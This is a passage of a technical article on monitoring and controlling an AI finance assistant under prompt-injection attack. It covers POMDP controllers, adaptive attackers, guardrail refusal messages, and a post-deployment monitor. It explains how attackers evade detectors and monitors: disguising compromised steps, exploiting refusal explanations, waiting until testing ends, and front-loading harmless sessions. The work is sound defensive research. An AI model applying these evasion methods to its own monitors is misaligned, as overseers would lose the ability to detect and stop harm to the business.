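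The designer should tune each baseline on the cost tasks. Where possible, each baseline should also have the same review budget as the controller, which might otherwise do better only because it requests more reviews. Comparing the controller with an ideal one that knows the true state, like the one in Hammar and Stadler's network tests, also shows how much harm better detection could still prevent.

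The fixed restriction may be hard to beat for large payments, where the cost calculation already favoured a permanent limit.

### What to measure

Severity-weighted harm is the total harm per 100 sessions, measured in the units of the cost table. Unlike a plain attack success rate, it distinguishes a leaked phone list from a fraudulent payment. The designer should also list the severe losses one by one.

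An evaluation should report the share of employees' tasks that the assistant completes separately for sessions with and without an attack. A controller that ends every suspicious session can do badly on this measure during attacks even if it does well otherwise.

Interventions per 100 sessions measure how often the controller interrupts the work, and human minutes measure how much reviewing time this takes. If an average session contains four sensitive calls and each review takes two minutes, reviewing every call takes 800 minutes per 100 sessions, while a controller that sends one call in eight to a person reduces this to 100 minutes. These estimates need real reviewers for at least some of the sessions, with harmful calls mixed in among the harmless ones, because a simulated reviewer who always approves can't reproduce human mistakes or fatigue.

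The delay is the number of steps from compromise to the first mitigation that would stop the attack. The average delay over detected attacks falls when the controller misses the slow ones, so the designer should report missed attacks separately. It also helps to count how often the controller acted before the first irreversible step.

The designer can check the belief's calibration in bands, as with a detector score, but the result depends on the mix of test sessions. If every test session contains a planted email, compromises will be more common than a hazard rate of 0.01 implies, and a correct controller will appear underconfident. The designer can correct for this by giving attacked sessions less weight.

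Together, the measures can help locate a fault:

| Design fault | How it shows in the test |
|---|---|
| Hazard rate too high | Beliefs in quiet sessions exceed the true share of compromises, and clean sessions have many interventions |
| Same evidence counted twice | Far fewer than 90% of steps with a belief of 90% are compromised, and interventions cluster around a few odd emails |
| No exposed state | Immediate attacks do little harm, but attacks that wait several steps do much more |
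| Mitigation silences a detector | Beliefs are accurate before the first mitigation and too low afterwards, and harm occurs once tools return |
| Observation model fits old attacks only | Calibration is good on the model tasks and poor on the final tasks |
| Harm costed too low | Beliefs are accurate, but the controller knowingly allows expensive risks |
| Reviewers overloaded | Much of the remaining harm comes from calls that a person approved |

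### The objection to fixed probabilities

The main objection to this approach is that a POMDP assumes fixed probabilities, but an attacker can choose how a compromise looks. In the example, the strong alert is 20 times as likely under compromise only because the attacks in the data triggered it that often. An attacker who learns what triggers the alert can avoid it. Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences against prompt injection.

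In the extreme case, a compromised step looks exactly like a clean one, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and the detectors provide no information. If the controller's model accounts for this, its belief rises only with exposure, from 1% after one step to 39.5% after 50. With the one-step thresholds from the cost table, it would scope down from step 3, ask a person from step 23 and end the session at step 161, regardless of what happened during the session.

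A controller without this information would do worse. Its belief would mostly stay near the quiet-session floor of 1.3%, where allowing the step has the lowest expected loss. It would therefore rarely stop the attacker, and its records would show a long series of low readings.

### Planning for a less visible attacker

A designer can plan for attackers who are harder to detect than those in the data. The designer defines a range of plausible observation models and chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss over that range.

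Suppose an attacker can make half of the compromised steps look like clean ones. The probabilities under compromise then lie halfway between the two original columns:

| Symbol | Clean | Compromised, as fitted | Compromised, half disguised | New likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Weak alert | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.195 | 2.2 |
| Strong alert | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.105 | 10.5 |

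A strong alert at the first step now raises the belief to 9.6% instead of 17%. The evidence from a compromised assistant falls from 0.666 to 0.222 nats per step. At one false alarm in 1,000 steps, this raises the approximate limit on detection delay from 10 steps to 31.

The harm falls mostly on innocent sessions. Because quiet steps are weaker evidence of safety, the controller's belief that a long quiet session is under attack settles at about 3.5%, above the 2.7% threshold for scoping down. The controller would therefore restrict an ordinary assistant almost permanently.

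The designer also has to assume a limit on how well an attacker can disguise an attack. If the range includes an attacker who looks completely clean, the worst case is the timetable again. A test team that tries to evade the detectors can suggest a limit, but a real attacker may still do better.

### Treating the attacker as a player

In his thesis, Hammar replaces the POMDP with a partially observed stochastic game, in which the attacker also has actions and a strategy. Written with costs, the defender looks for

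$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\sigma}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\sigma}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,C(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the defender's policy and $\sigma$ the attacker's strategy. The defender prepares for whichever strategy would cost it most.

Hammar makes two pessimistic assumptions about the attacker. The first is that the attacker sees everything, including the true state and the defender's alerts, and can therefore calculate the defender's belief. The second is that the attacker wants exactly the opposite of what the defender wants. This can be a poor description of a thief, who wants a payment and gains nothing from a delayed supplier bill.

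In one of Hammar's games, the attacker decides when to start an intrusion and when to abandon it, and the defender decides when to use each of seven defensive actions. Hammar estimated the alert probabilities from 23,000 intervals of 30 seconds on a copy of a company network. He approximated the solution by fictitious play, in which both sides start with random strategies. In each round, each side learns the best response to the other's current strategy, then adopts a random mixture of all the responses it has learned so far. A run of 500 rounds took about five hours in simulation.

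He compared the learned defender with two fixed rules, one that acted on every alert and one based on Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system. Both rules performed worse as the attacker learned, while the learned defender improved. The defender fared worst when it put the probability that an intrusion was under way at about 25%, which is high enough to leave it uncertain but too low for it to use up its actions.

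This answers only part of the objection, because the attacker in the game controls only the timing. Once an intrusion begins, the software chooses the attack steps at random, and the alert probabilities for that state stay the same. But the author of a planted email can also choose wording that changes those probabilities. To model this, the designer would have to list the attacker's possible styles and estimate the detectors' readings for each one. The belief would also become less certain, because updating it would require assuming an attacker strategy.

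Solving these games can also take a lot of computing time, because they are generally even harder than POMDPs and often grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Responses through Recursive Decomposition* (2023) splits such a game into smaller ones that can be solved in parallel. Its method came close to optimal defender strategies in reasonable time, while an established algorithm made little progress. A game for the finance assistant with two states and three symbols would be small by comparison, and its designer would have more trouble listing the attack styles than computing a solution.

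### Signals that the attacker cannot shape

Some evidence is hard to disguise because the attacker doesn't write it. An attacker controls every word of the planted email and influences what the assistant says about its plans. But to steal money, the attacker must get the assistant to pay an account the attacker can use. The wording of an email can't change whether that account is in the supplier register, unless the assistant can edit the register.

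Suppose 90% of fraudulent payments and 5% of genuine ones go to unregistered accounts. A payment to an unregistered account then has a likelihood ratio of 18 in favor of fraud, and an attacker can lower that ratio only by finding a way to profit from payments to registered suppliers.

The signal arrives only just before the harm, so the controller can't use it to remove the planted email at step 3 and must be able to hold the payment when it is requested. Like any allowlist, the signal also flags new suppliers. For payments, a fixed rule may do the same job more simply.

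### Revising the defence after failures

The designer can also keep refitting the model as attacks change. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* automates a similar process with a system called HARD, which defends an agent with a written security policy in the agent's context and a set of rules that check proposed actions. After a batch of runs, HARD collects those in which an attack succeeded or the agent failed its task. A language model decides which of the two should have prevented each failure, and another language model rewrites it with as few changes as possible. HARD then repeats the process with the revised defence.

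The researchers tested the revised defences on tasks that HARD had not used to revise them. According to the main table, the defences reduced the success rate of indirect prompt injection from 20.5% without a defence to 1.3%, and the success rate of memory poisoning from 63.9% to 13.9%. The paper's text instead gives the reduced rates as 1.0% and 6.7%, and doesn't explain the difference.

The gains against adaptive attackers were smaller in one of two tests. When the attacker refined a hostile request in response to the agent's behaviour, 26.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 30.1% for the best handcrafted defence. When the attacker spread the request over several turns, the rate was 12.1% with both parts, 4.8% with the written policy alone and 24.1% with the best handcrafted defence. The researchers suggest that the rules caught superficial patterns and left the policy with fewer failures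 to learn from.

Revision can also make the agent less useful under attack, which tests without attacks miss. With one of the four language models tested as the editor, the success rate of attacks through poisoned memory fell from 63.9% to 20.3%. The agent still completed 94.9% of tasks when there was no attack, but its completion rate under attack fell from 57.8% to 7.2%. The other three models raised that rate to between 74% and 86%.

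Each revision of a POMDP controller requires further work. A new detector has new error rates, so the designer has to re-estimate the observation model and recompute the thresholds. Failures that guided the revision can't serve as final tests, so the company needs new tasks every time. Even then, a revision only helps against later attacks of a similar kind.

### What a refusal tells the attacker

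An attacker can also learn from the controller's messages. In an example from Man and colleagues, a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment, and the landlord's notice contains both a legitimate increase and a planted request to pay a new account. If the guardrail refuses without giving a reason, the agent may give up on the legitimate increase. If it explains that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the attacker can forge a second record. A safer message is that the user's request covers the amount but not the recipient. The agent can then correct the payment, and the message doesn't reveal a condition that the attacker could meet with a false document.

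FORK trains a guardrail to write messages like the last one. The guardrail and a simulated attacker take turns improving their written instructions. The attacker reads every refusal, and a program checks the environment's state to see which harmful and benign objectives were met. The guardrail also faces earlier versions of the attacker, so that fixing a new weakness doesn't reopen an old one. Training used 65 pairs of tasks that did not appear in the final tests.

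Man and colleagues compared different kinds of refusal in FORK-World, using Qwen3-Next-80B as the agent:

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Users' tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| Fixed refusal message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanations under handwritten rules | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Explanations after FORK training | 31.1% | 68.4% |

When the guardrail followed handwritten rules, its explanations helped attackers much more than users. Training removed most of that disadvantage, but it also changed the guardrail's decisions, and each result with a guardrail comes from a single version of it. A further comparison used a stronger guardrail model, kept the trained decision rules the same, and varied only the messages. Replacing a fixed message with trained explanations raised task completion from 60.1% to 86.1%, while the attack success rate barely changed,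 from 22.6% to 22.1%.

The finance controller's refusals should therefore not mention any condition that someone could meet by sending another email. "The account must match the supplier register" is fairly safe if only authorised staff can change the register, but "The account must appear on a second invoice" is unsafe because an attacker could email that invoice. The final test must also show these messages to the adaptive attacker. Explaining refusals raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo only from 1.2% to 2.7%, but the attacks there did not use the explanations.

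### After the controller has passed

Even a large test with adaptive attackers covers only what happened during the test. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, studies an attacker who does nothing until a system has passed and then begins. Let $v$ be the probability of a harmful event per trial when the attacker is active, $p$ the probability otherwise, and $1-\gamma$ the probability that a clean system passes (this $\gamma$ is not the discount). If nobody checks the next $H$ trials, the expected number of additional harmful events is at least

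$$H\,(v-p)\,(1-\gamma).$$

Suppose an attacker waits until the test is over, and the system has a 95% chance of passing. If the attacker then succeeds in 50% of 1,000 sessions and there is no other source of harm, the expected number of harmful sessions is 475. A stricter test doesn't lower this number if clean systems still pass equally often, because the attacker's behaviour during the test looks the same as no attack. The result assumes the attacker can tell when the test has ended and still has access afterwards. Both assumptions are plausible for a stranger who can email the finance office at any time.

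Singh demonstrated the effect with a banking agent in AgentDojo. He ran the same four tasks with and without an attack, starting from each of 48 histories in which the agent had passed. The attacked continuations produced 96 violations in 192 tasks. The continuations without an attack produced none in 191 tasks, and one more task timed out. If the timeout is counted as a violation, the attack added 1.98 violations per four tasks on average, with a 95% interval of 1.67 to 2.29.

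Hiding the end of the test may not prevent this. In another experiment, a language model played the attacker and received only hints, correct 80% of the time, about whether the test was still running. On average, it put the probability that the test was over at 7% during the test and 74% afterwards. After the test, it caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 when the hints were random. This difference is no longer clear if missing results are counted against it.

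The company therefore needs to keep watching for a change in the failure rate. Singh proposes a monitor that compares an accepted rate $p_0$ with many higher rates $r_1,\dots,r_H$, spaced evenly between $p_0$ and 1. After $t$ trials with $K_t$ harmful events, it computes

$$M_t=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\left(\frac{r_j}{p_0}\right)^{K_t}\left(\frac{1-r_j}{1-p_0}\right)^{t-K_t}$$

and permanently stops the system once $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. If the true rate never exceeds $p_0$, the chance of a false alarm over all $H$ trials is at most $\alpha$. The number of harmful events above the accepted rate can grow only roughly with the square root of $H$, even if the attacker knows the rule and sees the current value of $M_t$.

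In 48 live deployments under attack, of 24 tasks each, this monitor reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per deployment. It raised no alarms in 48 deployments without an attack. However, it stopped 45 of the attacked deployments early, and the average number of tasks performed fell from 24 to 12.21. Violations per task performed fell only from 0.50 to 0.31, so much of the reduction came from performing fewer tasks.

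An attacker can delay detection by starting with harmless sessions. With an accepted rate of 1%, 1,000 sessions and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the monitor stops the assistant immediately if the first session is harmful. If 500 harmless sessions come first and every later session is harmful, it stops the assistant only after the sixteenth harmful session. A running sum with a floor at zero could react sooner, because the earlier harmless sessions would not offset the later harmful ones.

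The monitor counts harmful outcomes across sessions, so it complements a controller that judges each step within a session. It needs reliable, prompt records of those outcomes. If the finance office discovers fraudulent payments only when it reconciles its accounts at the end of the month, an attacker may have several weeks before the monitor counts the first payment.
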